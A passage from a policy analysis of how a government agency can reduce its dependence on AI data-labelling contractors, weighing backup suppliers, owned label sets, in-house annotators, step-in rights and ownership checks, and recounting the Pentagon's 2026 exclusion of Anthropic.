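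The second firm has an advantage that the totals don't fully reflect. The agency can still label the most urgent images, such as those of a newly discovered weapon, with a fifth of its normal output, but with none its only option is to use analysts who have other work to do.

The second firm also adds costs in years when the main firm doesn't fail. At roughly $178,000 per worker per year, the estimated rate for Scale's earlier Army contract, 100 annotators cost $17.8 million a year. Suppose a second secure room, a second set of managers and extra training add $2 million a year, and the main firm has a 5% chance of failing in any year. The second firm then pays for itself only if it prevents at least $40 million of harm per failure, since 5% of $40 million is $2 million.

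The 380 annotator-months that the second firm saves would have cost about $5.6 million. The second firm is therefore worth paying for only if the delay it prevents would do about seven times that much harm. That is plausible for a system that finds missile launchers during a war, but much less so for one that maps coastlines. Competition might also lower the main firm's prices, which would make the second firm easier to justify, but the agency would have to make sure both firms applied its guidelines in the same way.

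NASA paid for similar protection in 2014, when it hired both Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing's capsule had serious faults on its first crewed flight, in 2024, and NASA brought the two astronauts home in a SpaceX capsule the following year.

### Owning the labels and class lists

Owning the finished labels is much cheaper than paying a second firm. Federal data-rights rules often favour the agency, but the agency still needs an up-to-date copy of the labels on its own computers and a written log of difficult decisions.

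For example, anyone can download the xView dataset's images, bounding boxes and class list without asking the firm that employed the annotators. A secret programme could keep the same kinds of files on a government network.

An agency can test whether its package is complete by giving it to ten annotators at another firm and seeing if they reach the usual pass mark. Ten people for four weeks would cost about $137,000, at $178,000 a year each. If the annotators keep asking questions that only the current supplier can answer, the agency knows what to add while that supplier can still help.

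Mohamed makes a related point for Scale, that an agency can easily change its AI model but is committed for years to its choice of how much of the system to build or buy. Scale sells such systems, so it benefits if agencies worry less about which model they choose. But he is right that the model is often easier to replace than the data and software around it, and an agency that owns its labels can use them to train later models.

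### Hiring annotators directly

An agency that employs its own annotators keeps them when a supplier closes, and it shares its secrets with fewer outside companies. But in-house annotators can still lose their jobs to budget cuts. Tesla moved its labelling in-house after finding an outside firm slow and its quality disappointing, and by 2021 it had more than 1,000 people doing the work. The next year it dismissed about 200 employees, many of them annotators, and closed the office where they worked.

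Meta's experience in 2026 shows that staff may also resent having to label data. It moved engineers into a unit of about 6,500 people, where some of them had to do this work. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) describes the unit as in open revolt and reports that even Meta's chief technology officer called the reorganisation "atrocious". *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that Meta had cut about 8,000 jobs that spring and reassigned another 7,000 people, so labelling was not the staff's only complaint.

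Meta had priority access to Scale's data operations but still used its own engineers as annotators. It may have wanted their knowledge of software or preferred to keep the tasks secret. Using engineers who could be designing models is expensive, and they are likely to resent the work.

Governments would face much the same problem if their analysts labelled images, because they would have less time for analysis. A small permanent team is more realistic. Ten people could maintain the class list, label the secret test images and train a new supplier's staff in an emergency. The agency would still buy most of its labels from outside suppliers.

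### Taking over a failed supplier's work

A contract can let an agency temporarily run a supplier's operation, using the firm's software and paying its staff directly. In the worked example, an agency that acted fast enough to keep all 100 annotators would lose only days or weeks of labels.

The British government had to improvise when Carillion, a construction and services company with about 420 public contracts, collapsed in January 2018. It provided £150 million to keep hospitals, schools and prisons supplied while it found replacements. The government has since asked suppliers of its most important services to plan for their own failure. These plans cost relatively little, but the government has to check that they are still accurate.

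Timing is the main difficulty. American bankruptcy law generally blocks clauses that take effect just because a company files for bankruptcy, and a court may have to approve any transfer of the company's property. The agency's right should begin earlier, for example when the firm misses a payroll or a second delivery. Staff will not wait long without pay, and Sama's annotators began losing their jobs about seven months before news of its liquidation.

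A government has a stronger position if it owns the building and equipment. The US Department of Energy owns the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory and hires a contractor to run it. When a new contractor took over in 2018, most employees stayed and worked for it. NGA could similarly provide the secure rooms and networks itself and hire a firm to manage the annotators. It would have to pay for the rooms, but a replacement firm would not need a year or more to build its own.

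### Checking owners and customers

Checks on a supplier's owners and customers can reveal conflicts of interest. An agency could learn, for example, that the supplier is about to sell half its shares to an AI developer, or that a large Chinese customer has influence over it. These checks give little warning of bankruptcy, and they would not have stopped the theft from Mercor.

American reviews focus mostly on foreign ownership, but Britain's law also applies to British buyers. Since January 2022, a buyer has had to notify the British government before taking more than 25% of the shares or votes in a company that does certain kinds of sensitive AI work. The government then has 30 working days to clear the purchase or begin a full review. A similar American rule would probably have covered Meta's stake in Scale, since the British test counts shares as well as votes.

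The rule delays every deal it covers, including harmless ones, and investors may offer less for a company whose sale needs approval. An agency can get part of the rule's benefit from a contract that requires 60 days' notice of any large sale and lets the agency leave without a penalty. These terms are useful only if the agency has another supplier it can use.

Customer checks cost the supplier more, and a ban on Chinese customers could drive some firms away from government work. For most contracts, it makes more sense to require suppliers to list their large customers and use separate teams for sensitive work. Outright bans are better kept for firms that see secret images.

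### The Pentagon excludes Anthropic

In early 2026 the US government went much further and tried to exclude a supplier whose product it was already using. In July 2025 the Pentagon had signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's model, Claude, was running on secret networks. Anthropic prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to remove the two restrictions.

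On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously used mainly against foreign companies. OpenAI announced its own agreement for work on secret networks the same night.

Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the president's order and one version of the designation. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second version, which was based on a different law, so the company remained excluded from Pentagon contracts while the cases continued.

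The Pentagon had reason to worry about depending on AI developers, which can restrict a model or stop updating it. Officials argued that a private company should not be able to decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. A labelling firm has less of this power because it cannot take back labels it has already delivered. Still, the Pentagon could have ended Anthropic's contract and bought from the other three developers without calling Anthropic a security risk. Using that designation in a contract dispute makes it a less reliable warning about sabotage or spying.

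The six-month limit is less than half the 15 months NGA took to replace Scale. The Pentagon could set a short deadline partly because it already had agreements with three other developers. It still needed months because each unit had to move its work to a new model and test the results.

The exclusion could also have affected labelling firms. Hegseth first announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Mercor, which counts Anthropic among its largest customers, told its staff in July that it had won a federal contract. If that contract was with the military and the broad ban had applied, Mercor would have had to choose between the contract and Anthropic, and would almost certainly have kept Anthropic. According to Anthropic, the formal notice was narrower and covered only the use of Claude in work for the Pentagon. Under a broader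 notice, the Pentagon could have lost some of its labelling firms over a dispute unrelated to their work.
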